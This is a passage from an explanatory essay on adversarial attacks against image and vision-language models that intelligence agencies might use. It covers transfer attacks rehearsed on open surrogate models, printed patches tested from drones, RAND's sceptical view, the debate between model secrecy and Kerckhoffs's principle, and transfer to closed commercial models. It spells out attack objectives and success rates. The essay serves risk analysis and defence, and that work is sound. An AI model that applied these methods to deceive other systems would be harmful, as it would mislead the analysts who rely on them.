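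The inventing attack also transferred to OpenAI's most popular CLIP model, which the researchers had not used as a surrogate. That model gave the noise the chosen label 77.8% of the time on the pet task and 94.0% on the 20-category task. But anyone who opened the file would see patterned noise, so this attack could not fake a convincing missile base. It could produce false alarms until operators stopped trusting the system, which Comiter lists as a possible aim of an attacker. To fake a base, the state would have to start from a real photograph of an empty field, and Inkawhich and colleagues left such attacks on natural photographs to future work.

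### When the guess is wrong

The most popular model was a poor surrogate. An attack built on it alone reduced that model's accuracy on the pet task to 7.0%, but the other seven models still averaged 57.6%. It was the weakest of the six single surrogates on all four tasks. If an attacker using it had a one-in-five chance of guessing the target correctly, the expected accuracy would be 0.2 × 7.0 + 0.8 × 57.6, or about 47%. Using the two LAION models as surrogates lowered accuracy far below that without any correct guess, so choosing good surrogates mattered more in this experiment than identifying the target.

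The researchers also attacked two non-CLIP models, the larger versions of DINOv2 and SWAG. SWAG had learned from loosely labelled photographs. Each model had a simple classifier on top, trained on the pet pictures.

| Surrogates | Accuracy left on larger DINOv2 | Accuracy left on larger SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models | 38.1% | 11.0% |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 3.2% | 14.7% |
| Smaller SWAG | 70.3% | 10.6% |
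| Two CLIP models and smaller DINOv2 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Two CLIP models and smaller SWAG | 30.6% | 4.8% |

An attacker who rehearsed on SWAG and then faced DINOv2 would mostly have failed. Rehearsing on a mix of models reduced that risk, and Inkawhich and colleagues concluded that an adversary might not have to "try that hard". But the mix that worked best against DINOv2 included a smaller model from the same family. When the mix left that model out, DINOv2 still got nearly a third of the pictures right, so knowing the target's family helped a great deal.

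Later evidence is mixed. *JECA^2* (2026) attacks models that judge whether an image is fake and explain why. Its attack succeeded 38.5% of the time when carried from one such model to another and 45.2% with several surrogates, but much less often on closed commercial products. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that attacks on models with built-in defences worked better, on average, if the surrogate had defences too, so attackers also have to guess whether the target has them. Some published success rates may also be too high. Wang and colleagues note that several studies test images with fractional pixel values, which attackers often cannot keep when saving an image as an ordinary file.

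However, models may be growing more alike. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that when several language models train on the outputs of the same "teacher" model, an attacker needs fewer distinct attacks to break the whole group. Their attacks on language models were designed to get harmful answers, so it is unclear whether the finding also applies to making a model misread a forged memo. It is well established that an attack can work even when the attacker guesses wrong about which model the target uses, but how often this would happen against an agency's current system is unknown.

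### The assumption that nobody fine-tunes

Inkawhich and colleagues assumed that the target model's owner would use the foundation model as downloaded, adding at most a simple classifier. They called this one of their only key assumptions. They expected the practice to spread, and quoted the developers of DINOv2 advertising that fine-tuning was optional. They also cited earlier work on attacking fine-tuned models, but in that work the attacker knew which model the owner had started from. At least one intelligence agency has since said that it is training commercial models on its own past reporting, so the assumption may not hold for the models that intelligence agencies use.

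The paper describes the models of mid-2023, and vision encoders have diversified since then. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) shows that the older LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same CLIP encoder, while the newer Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each use a different one. The Air Force researchers also did not test satellite imagery. They worked mainly with images of pets, food and general subjects, and fed the altered files directly into the models.

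### Rehearsal that the agency cannot see

An agency cannot see a rehearsal on a downloaded model, though the owner of a closed model can record the queries. Training a custom surrogate need not expose the attacker either. Comiter gives the example of a military system that recognises an enemy's aircraft. The enemy can collect similar data from its own aircraft and train a copy without stealing the original training data. The state with the airfield could likewise photograph its own launchers as often as it liked.

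The agency eventually receives the doctored photograph and can examine it, but Comiter doubted that this would help much. A careful adversary would save the attack for an important occasion, and it can be hard to tell an attacked model from one that is simply performing badly. Comiter therefore wanted organisations to consider how easily an adversary could attack a system, and decide how much to rely on AI, before building it. Comiter suggested that recognising enemy aircraft might be a poor use of AI.

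Jennifer Ewbank, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation from 2019 to 2024, gave a broader warning in a column for The Cipher Brief. Ewbank described an adversary subtly manipulating the AI that supports intelligence analysis so that it misses important patterns or produces misleading conclusions, and called this "a growing concern among security professionals". Ewbank did not base the warning on shared models or offline rehearsal, and cited no case in which an adversary had deceived an intelligence agency's AI.

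## The view that the danger is overstated

The Air Force researchers fed altered files directly into the models they attacked. Sceptics reply that an adversary can seldom do this to an intelligence agency, and that an adversary who must paint, print or build a deception will usually find ordinary camouflage cheaper and more reliable. The fullest version of this argument is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for RAND, an American policy research institute. The paper concludes that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US defence department than academic research implies.

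### RAND's scenario

In RAND's scenario, the United States uses optical cameras, radar and intercepted signals to search for a valuable enemy asset. AI searches all the data, and people check only what it reports, so the enemy wants it to report nothing. A trick that works on one kind of sensor will probably fail on the others, since a printed pattern that fools a camera does nothing to a radio receiver.

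Zhang and colleagues assumed that the enemy in their scenario could not alter the image files, and so would have to change the asset itself, its surroundings or the signals it sends out. Altering the files would require breaking into American networks, and an intruder who had done that could cause more serious damage than changing pixels. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, likewise argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that once attackers have access to a network, ordinary hacking is often more practical than calculating misleading inputs.

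### The drone trials

To test this, the RAND team drove a Jeep Wrangler, standing in for the asset, around a remote site with dense foliage and open high desert. A drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet, with and without adversarial patches. An adversarial patch is a conspicuous pattern designed to mislead a model. An attacker puts it on or near an object instead of altering the whole image. The team attached some patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

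They used three object detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images. The attacker knew everything about each detector, and the team designed the patches to survive printing and changes of scale. When the team digitally pasted the patches into images, detection fell to nearly zero on all three models. The printed patches were much less effective. From about 100 feet up, they could confuse a detector about the Jeep's location, for example by making it report two objects instead of one. Above roughly that height, the camera could not resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared.

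These trials were small, and Zhang and colleagues described the effect of the printed patches without giving a success rate. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, two had not been trained on desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. Real surveillance would usually be harder to fool. The drone stayed within about 0.4 km of the Jeep, whereas the team thought a surveillance aircraft might look from 250 km away. They estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work from that distance, which rules out vehicles and leaves only fixed sites. The state with the airfield would have room for one, but any analyst who opened the picture would notice it.

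They also argued that video would defeat even a very good patch. If a patch fools the detector in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector still identifies the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so the correct identifications would probably come in bursts, with longer gaps between them. The argument also doesn't apply to an agency that has only one satellite photograph, in which the same patch would hide the vehicle 99 times out of 100.

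### From a painted surface to a model's input

The patches failed at a distance because a camera averages all the light that falls within one pixel. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a simple formula for the loss. Suppose a pattern has R small squares of colour across a width of s metres, and each pixel of the image covers g metres of ground. The number of squares that fall within the width of one pixel is

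ρ = R × g / s.

The decal was 2 metres wide and had 256 squares across. Each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so the camera blended about seven squares into each pixel's width (ρ ≈ 7). The whole decal was only about 36 pixels wide in the image.

Satellite images usually show less detail than this. Some of those used in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues, 2023) had pixels covering 30 centimetres, so the same decal would be fewer than seven pixels wide. It would have to be almost 11 metres across to be 36 pixels wide again.

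Several other things change the pattern before it reaches the model. If the camera is 60 degrees from directly overhead, a pattern on a flat roof looks half as long in one direction. Sun, shade and haze shift its colours, and a printer can reproduce only some colours. Software then compresses the image, partly by discarding fine variations, and often shrinks it to the size the model accepts. Shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height turns every 16 pixels into one. These changes may remove a fine perturbation while usually leaving a launcher's outline intact.

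Attackers can prepare for these changes by simulating them. They generate many versions of the scene, with different distances, angles and lighting, and look for the pattern δ that minimises the average of

S(T(δ)),

where T is one simulated set of conditions and S is the model's score for "vehicle". But a pattern that has to work in many conditions is weaker in each of them. Shrestha and colleagues measured this on 24 simulated images taken from directly overhead, using a model that the attacker knew completely. When they computed a separate printable pattern for each image, the attack succeeded every time. When one printable pattern had to serve for all vehicles, it succeeded on 41.7% of the same images. On their full test set that pattern succeeded 12.7% of the time, while a plain grey square of the same size succeeded 8.2% of the time, so most of its effect may have come simply from covering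 part of the roof.

Restricting the pattern to colours that the researchers' printer could produce did not consistently weaken it. The restricted pattern worked better on three of six models that outline objects from a fixed list, and worse on some other models.

### Newer tests with printed patches

Printed patches have since worked from higher than RAND's 100 feet. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put paper patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from about 40 metres (130 feet) above a street and about 60 metres (200 feet) above a car park. On the street, the patches reduced the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present to between 20% and 34% of the normal level. The car park results varied more, and in one sunlit test confidence stayed at 75% of normal.

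Woo and Lee also tried patterned strips laid around the car. In computer tests these worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 85.5%, against 72.6% for the roof patch. On the real street they did worse than the roof patches, so an attacker who had rehearsed only on a computer would have chosen the wrong design. In one street test, the strips left the detector with 75% of its confidence.

The two sets of trials do not contradict each other, because the height at which a patch stops working depends on the camera. Woo and Lee's attacker also had complete knowledge of the detector. Part of the drop in confidence may have come from covering the roof, since a random pattern cut confidence by 29% in their computer tests. Lower confidence hides a car only if it falls below the threshold at which the agency's software reports one.

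Other physical tests of printed patches have had mixed results. An earlier one, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), also placed patches on and around cars; according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), they cut the detector's scores by 25% to 85%. Shrestha and colleagues printed their own decals and detected no effect, but they may have had too few images. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%, and their trial could rule out only rates above 13.3%. These tests make RAND's 100-foot limit look too strict for low-flying drones. They do not extend to satellites, because at 30 centimetres per pixel, Woo and Lee's roof patch would be about four pixels long.

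### Cheaper ways to deceive

Even where an optimised attack works, an adversary may have an easier option. Zhang and colleagues tested this on software that identifies the speaker in an intercepted recording. Using Mandarin clips from 100 people, they compared an optimised attack, which adds static too faint to hear, with three crude changes to the recording.

| Change to the recording | Average accuracy in identifying the speaker |
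|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimised attack | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate means storing fewer measurements of the sound each second. A 10% cut greatly reduced accuracy, though a listener would not notice the change.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the optimised attack, which was designed to mislead transcription software rather than to disguise a speaker. The team used it to alter a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that the software transcribed it as "continue forward", which static cannot do. It also left fewer statistical traces than the crude changes. But it required full knowledge of the model, and it stopped working when the team played the audio into a microphone and sent it by radio. A newer attack on speaker identification needs less knowledge of the model and had succeeded in 34% to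 68% of transfer tests, and the team thought that audio attacks might be approaching practical use.

For radar, they simulated a one-foot-wide metal reflector, which shows up as a bright spot, on top of each vehicle. A detector's score for finding and naming vehicles, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 57 to 32. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, the score returned to 56. They thought reflectors were a poor choice anyway, because a bright spot attracts attention. They expected most attacks to work only once, since the defender can retrain a model on any example it finds. They acknowledged that attacks designed to hide something are hard to find, because nothing alerts the defender.

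The argument that attackers have easier methods is older than RAND's report. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that more than fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives an image, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model gets it wrong. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could see, and found no compelling example. Many papers gave the example of someone subtly altering a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of AI and works in any light. Similarly, someone trying to get past both a face scanner and a guard would do better with a good disguise than with patterned glasses that fool only the scanner.

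Putting launchers at an airfield in a hangar or under a net hides them from analysts as well as software. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about most of the hiding attacks they studied. They also cited the knowledge such attacks require, although in their own small laboratory test, an attacker who knew little about the model did nearly as much damage as one who knew everything about it.

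An intelligence service does have more use for subtlety than most attackers. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that a less visible change may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. A state running a deception for years would value both advantages.

### What real attackers have done

Known attacks on AI systems mostly fit the sceptics' account. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures, and found no case of an attacker using gradients. They also carried out the phishing study that NIST cites, which found attackers using crude methods. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible, the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

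Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by saying that attackers choose the working method that takes the least money, time and skill. Researchers rarely measure these. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the attacker's time and skill.

A public database would probably miss espionage. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. Later papers add little independent evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient attacks on software that detects network intruders, but cites Apruzzese for it. Smith and Ingram rely on both Apruzzese and RAND.

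The evidence about crude methods also has limited bearing on rehearsal, since a forger can revise a memo and test each draft on a downloaded model without computing gradients. If crude changes often fool AI, an adversary needs less skill to find one that works.

### Managing the risk without robust models

Some sceptics accept that attacks work but doubt that most organisations should pay to make their models robust, meaning hard to mislead. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, note that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation and usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. They compare the costs with a simple formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every mistake costs the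 same, and training is free, a robust model is worth having only if

z < A × p.

For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of its inputs, the robust version may lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The result changes if missing an attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake, as Raff and colleagues recognise. Suppose only one input in 1,000 is an attack, but missing it does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The full version of their formula then justifies giving up as much as 8.6 points of accuracy, compared with about 0.1 points if both errors were equally harmful. Intelligence agencies probably face very few attacks, any of which might be very harmful, so the formula does not settle the matter for them without figures that outsiders lack.

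Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper protections, including rules written by people, regular retraining, and random checks of the model's answers. For example, an agency's analysts could examine a random sample of the photographs in which its software found nothing. This would show whether attacks were common, but would almost certainly miss one doctored photograph among a million.

The 2023 preprint by Raff and colleagues also gives some support to the opposite view. They say that widely used pre-trained image models make some details of a system easy to guess, and they class attacks on such systems as "realistic" even when the attacker lacks full knowledge. They cite a study in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% with full knowledge. An adversary might still accept those odds. They also describe how outsiders studied Cylance, an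 antivirus product on sale to the public, and found text that made it accept malicious files. Raff and colleagues considered robust training one of the few workable defences in that case, because anyone could obtain the product and experiment on it. An agency that uses a publicly available model is in much the same position.

### What RAND left out

RAND's conclusions cover only attacks that hide an object by physical means, and Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work. The physical obstacles that make a fine pattern fail have little effect on a good decoy, because it keeps its shape when the image is blurred or shrunk.

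They also excluded attacks on digital files because they assumed the enemy would have to break into American systems. But intelligence agencies collect a lot of material that an adversary could have altered digitally before it was collected, such as photographs posted online, leaked documents and recordings. The state with the airfield could plant a doctored photograph using a social media account or access to the commercial archive, without entering the agency's network. The doctored photograph would then face only two of the obstacles that a painted pattern faces, compression and resizing.

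Satellite imagery gives no special protection against digital changes. Lanier and colleagues attacked a model that detected, with 92% accuracy, whether a 200-metre square of Rio de Janeiro contained a building. Standard attacks succeeded when the researchers had full knowledge of the model, and one that always worked took less than four minutes on average. But an attack designed to be physically possible, which used patterns on buildings to trigger a flaw planted during training, was weak.

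The detectors in RAND's trials recognised a fixed list of objects, whereas many newer models can look for whatever a user describes in words. Shrestha and colleagues tested one of these, CLIPSeg, which is based on CLIP. In simulation, decals developed on two conventional models succeeded against CLIPSeg in 41% to 55% of cases, on average, compared with 5% to 15% on the models used to develop them. These figures include any effect that a plain decal would have had. The results do not suggest that general models are harder to fool. However, CLIPSeg is much smaller than the commercial models that agencies now buy, and none of these physical trials tested a model of that kind.

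## The dispute over secret and custom-built models

An agency worried about rehearsal could train its own model instead of relying on one that its adversaries can also get, or it could hide which model it uses. It can do either without the other. If it published its custom model, an adversary could download the model and rehearse on it. If it secretly ran a popular open-weight model, an adversary might still fool it by attacking several popular models at once.

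People who want separate models usually want secret ones too. Their opponents cite a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works.

### The argument for separate models

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that it may be necessary to "insulate" military AI from commercial foundation models. Two of them work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and the third works at Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app. Much of their paper is about civilians. Commercial models absorb civilians' personal data in training, and that data could then help an army select targets.

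Their security argument rests mainly on traceability, a record of everything that went into a system and everyone who worked on it, which military engineering normally requires. Developers of commercial models train them on huge collections of web pages and employ many people to label data and rate answers, so nobody can fully trace what went in. A hostile contributor could plant a hidden weakness through the web pages, the labels or the ratings. Unlike rehearsal, this attack changes the model itself, but a shared model exposes an agency to both.

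Khlaaf and colleagues say research has shown that it is "always possible" to construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models and so get past any fine-tuning. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. In the Air Force researchers' tests, for example, attacks built on one family of models often failed on another. If the claim were true, a model that a defence ministry trained by the same methods would probably be vulnerable to the same attacks, which would undermine the case for insulation. Traceability is a better argument for insulation than the risk of rehearsal.

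Khlaaf and colleagues are cautious about military-only models as a remedy. They accept that such models would still make mistakes, and that an adversary who could observe a model's outputs might still extract information. They ask governments to find out whether these models can be built without commercial sources. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The Pentagon has since taken the opposite approach and plans to put frontier models on its secret networks.

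### The argument for secrecy

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, makes the official case for hiding details. Its *Machine learning principles* warns that attackers who know more about a model can build better attacks on it, and that even the size and format of the images it accepts are useful to them. It says pre-trained models save a great deal of money but may leave their users open to transfer attacks designed for the base model. It also recommends giving ordinary users the model's answer without detailed scores, because an attacker could use the scores to refine an input.

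This advice has a technical basis. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that releasing a model's design and parameters makes strictly stronger attacks possible, because computing gradients through the network is still the most efficient way to find inputs that mislead it. Publishing a cipher's design gives a codebreaker no comparable shortcut if the cipher is sound.

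The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study of how the US Air Force should test AI, partly supports the case for secrecy. It found that attacks requiring "unimpeded access" to a model were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with ordinary security. But the same chapter adds that such attacks may succeed if the adversary develops them on a more accessible model and then transfers them. The finding is therefore much less reassuring about an adversary who can rehearse on a similar model than about one who needs the Air Force's own.

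The committee also suggested considering "battle reserve" models. It did not define them, but presumably meant models that a force keeps unused until a war, as armed forces do with some radar settings. An adversary could not study how such a model reacts because the adversary would never have seen the model in use. This would be little help to an intelligence agency, which has to analyze photographs and intercepts every day in peacetime.

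### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One of them was, roughly, that the system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can change, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the rule as "The enemy knows the system being used."

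Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain why most security experts accept the principle. They agree that hiding a design can make it harder to attack, and they don't object to secrecy as one protection among several. They consider it dangerous as the main protection because it gives the owner false confidence and keeps away outsiders who might have found the faults. When NIST chooses a new cipher, it requires a public description of every candidate and invites researchers to break them. Companies then use the winning ciphers even in products whose overall design is secret. An intelligence agency could likewise build a secret pipeline from publicly tested parts.

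*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to AI by telling researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how their proposed defence works. A defence that survives such an attacker will also survive one who knows less, but the reverse is not true. The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives much the same reason for studying white-box attackers, whom it considers the worst case rather than the most realistic one.

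This advice concerns testing and does not require anyone to publish a model. An agency could test its model against simulated attackers who know everything about it, and still keep those details secret from real ones. Because testing and disclosure are separate decisions, Kerckhoffs's principle conflicts with secrecy much less than supposed.

The remaining objection to secrecy is that it hides weaknesses without removing them. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) gives an example. Training a model on adversarial examples often leaves it with gradients that no longer help an attacker, so it looks robust when attacked directly. But adversarial examples computed on a different model did more damage to it than those computed on the model itself, so an attacker could still find the weakness by rehearsing on another model.

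### Can more outsiders make a model safer?

Technology companies have joined the argument for openness. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Google, OpenAI, Meta, Palantir and many other firms also signed, says that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". It argues that transparency may prove more secure than obscurity for AI, as it can be for open-source software, but it does not discuss rehearsal. Many signatories make money from open models or services built on them.

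Two opinion pieces make the military version of the argument. One in Fortune (2026) says governments can run open models on their own machines, audit them and adapt them without depending on a supplier. The other, in Stars and Stripes (2026), says open models give the Pentagon a foundation it can inspect and adapt faster than any adversary. Independence from suppliers is a real advantage, as parts of the NSA learned when they lost access to Mythos 5. The claim about inspection is weaker, because nobody can tell from reading a few billion numbers that a model will overlook a launcher. Vassilev and colleagues caution that organisations may be unable to find vulnerabilities in a model's parameters as they often can find faults in source code.

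Outsiders can still help by testing an open model, but publishing a weakness they find may help attackers for longer than publishing a software bug would. Programmers can usually repair a bug once they find it, whereas the National Academies committee found that defences designed for known attacks do not work against novel ones.

### What could serve as the key?

A cipher's key has three useful properties. Its owner can replace it in moments. Its strength is measurable, because a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In a good cipher, an almost correct guess is as useless as a completely wrong one.

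Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender of an AI model may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the model. Several parts of an agency's system might meet both conditions.

| Possible key | Easy to replace? | Hard to discover? | Is a near guess useless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | No, the agency must retrain and retest | Yes, unless someone steals them or can query the model | No, a similar model may be enough |
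| Private training data | No, it may take years to collect | Mostly, though models can leak some of it | Unclear |
| Random changes to each input | Yes, the software makes new ones every time | Yes | No, an attacker can prepare for the whole range |
| The reporting threshold | Yes | Yes, if the agency's reactions stay hidden | No, a strong enough attack works at many thresholds |

The analogy fails in the last column. In the earlier example with four features, suppose the agency's secret is whether each of its model's four weights is positive or negative, which gives 16 possible combinations. If this were a lock with 16 possible keys, a single guess would open it one time in 16. But if every target starts from the same score, the photograph that the attacker doctored using the surrogate fools any target that shares at least three of the surrogate's four signs, which covers five of the 16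 combinations. Real models suit the attacker better than random signs would, because they tend to share features. For the same reason, retraining a model on the same data changes all its parameters but may not change the secret much.

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a classifier whose method is public but which depends on a secret key. They did not consider an attacker who knows everything, including the key, which is reasonable because no cipher is secure against such an attacker either. It is harder to show how much extra work an attacker must do without the key. Vassilev and colleagues note that cryptographers can often prove a system secure under stated conditions, while no such proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning methods. Most defences are in use because they seem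 to work, and one group of researchers broke 13 published ones.

*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), a paper on computer security in general, questions Kerckhoffs's rule itself. It objects that the rule requires a system to withstand "unhindered probing", which gives the attacker an advantage from the start. An intelligence agency does not have to allow such probing. But the paper also admits that people who rely on obscurity do so without any clear method, and that is still true of secret models. An agency cannot say how many weeks of work its secrecy adds for an adversary.

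Kerckhoffs's principle works in cryptography because engineers can replace a weak cipher with a strong one. They have no equally strong image or language model, even if they accept the drawbacks of robust training. An agency that rejected every model a fully informed attacker could fool would probably have none left to use. The principle is still a good guide to testing a model and deciding how far to trust it, but it is not a reason to reveal the model.

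### What separation costs

Building a separate model is expensive. Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, notes that large companies have an advantage because training a foundation model takes datasets, chips and specialists. An agency that built its own would probably get a weaker model, which might miss inconsistencies in a forged memo that a better one would catch. The loss in quality is likely to be smaller for narrow jobs. Khlaaf and colleagues say that models built for one military purpose do that job better than general ones, and software that looks for launchers does not need unrelated abilities such as drafting contracts.

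Updates also become slower. The National Academies committee recommended separating training data from operational networks, but acknowledged that this makes it harder to update models in near real time. Frequent updates are also risky, because an adversary who knows that an agency retrains on what it collects can plant material to shift the model in the adversary's favor. The NCSC says that a model that keeps learning is a "moving target" for attackers, but that its owner should treat each retrained version as a new model and may need to test it just as rigorously.

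A secret model will also have fewer testers. The NCSC advises owners to let outside researchers report and publish vulnerabilities, which they can hardly do if they cannot know the model exists. Staff with security clearances can do some of this work, but there are fewer of them, and they may share the developers' assumptions.

Dahlgren describes a compromise in which contractors start from an open model and modify it with classified information, much as they already do with open-source software. The agency would benefit from public testing of the base model and keep its own changes secret. But the adversary would have the base model too, and the NCSC warns that this arrangement may be open to transfer attacks.

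### The facts in dispute

Four factual questions determine whether any of these remedies is worth its drawbacks. People who think rehearsal is a serious danger disagree about these questions with people who do not.

1. **How often do attacks transfer to a model the attacker has never seen?** Khlaaf and colleagues think they can always be made to, while the case for secrecy assumes that they often fail. If attacks built on open models regularly fool closed ones, hiding a model achieves little.
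2. **How much does it help to know the training data?** The National Academies committee thought that exposing the data would give an adversary an important tool, even if the adversary could not alter it. If so, an agency's private archive may protect it better than a secret design does.
3. **Can the attacker send queries or get feedback?** An agency's model has no public interface, so an adversary may have to rely on whatever the agency's behaviour reveals. The less it reveals, the more secrecy is worth.
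4. **How much protection does customisation add?** Fine-tuning might block most rehearsed attacks or hardly any. The same question applies to training aimed specifically at attacks from public models, as in a method called PubDef.

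## Whether attacks built on open models fool closed commercial ones

Outsiders cannot test how often a rehearsed attack would fool an intelligence agency's model, but they can run similar tests on closed commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, some of which the Pentagon also uses. Results published in 2026 mostly favour the attacker. Images prepared entirely on free models misled closed ones in a large share of attempts, although it was much easier to stop a model from recognising what a picture showed than to make it give a particular wrong answer.

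The models in these tests are vision-language models, meaning language models with a vision encoder attached so that they can answer questions about pictures.

### Moving a photograph towards a target

The standard method resembles the Air Force researchers' inventing attack but starts from a real photograph instead of noise. The attacker chooses the photograph that people will see and a target image or phrase that the model should interpret it as. The attacker then makes small changes to the photograph until several public encoders represent it with an arrow close to the target's.

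If f₁ to fₖ are the public encoders and t is the target, the attacker looks for the image x that maximises

cos(f₁(x), f₁(t)) + cos(f₂(x), f₂(t)) + … + cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(t)),

while keeping every pixel value within the perturbation budget of its value in the source. Attackers usually also vary the image at random during the search, for example by cropping it, so that the result does not depend on one exact framing.

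Using several encoders works better than using one because the sum rewards changes that work on all of them. Suppose one change raises the cosine by 0.5 on the first encoder and not at all on two others, while another raises it by 0.3 on all three. An attacker with only the first encoder picks the first change, but an attacker with all three picks the second, which adds 0.9 to the sum instead of 0.5 and is more likely to work on an encoder the attacker has never seen. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also subtract a penalty when the scores differ between encoders, so the search favors changes that score similarly on all of them.

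### Why the attack carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple approximation for small changes. If the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε × G × cos θ,

where ε is the overall size of the change, G is the size of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the surrogate is identical to the target, cos θ is 1 and the attack has its full effect. If cos θ is 0.3, the attack has 30% of that effect, and the attacker would need a change more than three times as large to make up the difference. If the gradients are at right angles, the attack does nothing.

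G, the size of the target's gradients, depends only on the target, so some models are easier to fool whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues found that when they trained two models by the same method, the simpler one usually had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Simpler models also made better surrogates. A complex model's loss has many small bumps that depend on the particular examples it learned from, and an attack can settle on a bump that the target lacks. But attacks built on simpler surrogates needed larger and more visible changes. The tests were on telling handwritten 8s from 9s and recognising malicious Android apps, so they are weak evidence about which surrogate would work best against a large commercial model.

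An attacker cannot measure cos θ for a closed model, but Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured it between open ones in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. They built attacks on a CLIP model starting from a real photograph, random noise, or the average of all the images in a dataset. All three worked on the CLIP model. On ALBEF and TCL, which have different designs, the attacks that started from noise or the average image lost more of their strength than the one that started from a photograph, and the gradients were less well aligned. This suggests that part of an attack depends on the content of the picture and carries over to other models, while another part exploits quirks of the surrogate and mostly does not carry over.

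Nie and colleagues compared how the last few layers of two CLIP models and two open vision-language models organised the same 1,000 captioned photographs. Earlier attacks had relied on the final layer, but some of the closest matches between models came before it, so they designed their attack to use several late layers at once. The comparison requires access to a model's internals, so it could not include closed models, but the resulting attack worked well on them.

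The altered images also suggest why attacks transfer between models. Researchers at ETH Zurich started with random noise and changed it until public encoders matched it to the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". A figure resembling Musk appeared in the noise, along with legible fragments of the words. When the researchers asked Grok for a new picture based on this image, it produced a realistic one of Musk smoking. The attack had in effect drawn a faint picture of its target, which other models could also recognise. This would also explain why such changes are not completely invisible to people.

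### The ETH Zurich experiments

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the same researchers, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, ran the most detailed tests of what these attacks can make commercial models output. They used only public CLIP models as surrogates. They chose well-known techniques rather than inventing a stronger attack because they wanted to find out how little an attacker needs. Most of their experiments used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

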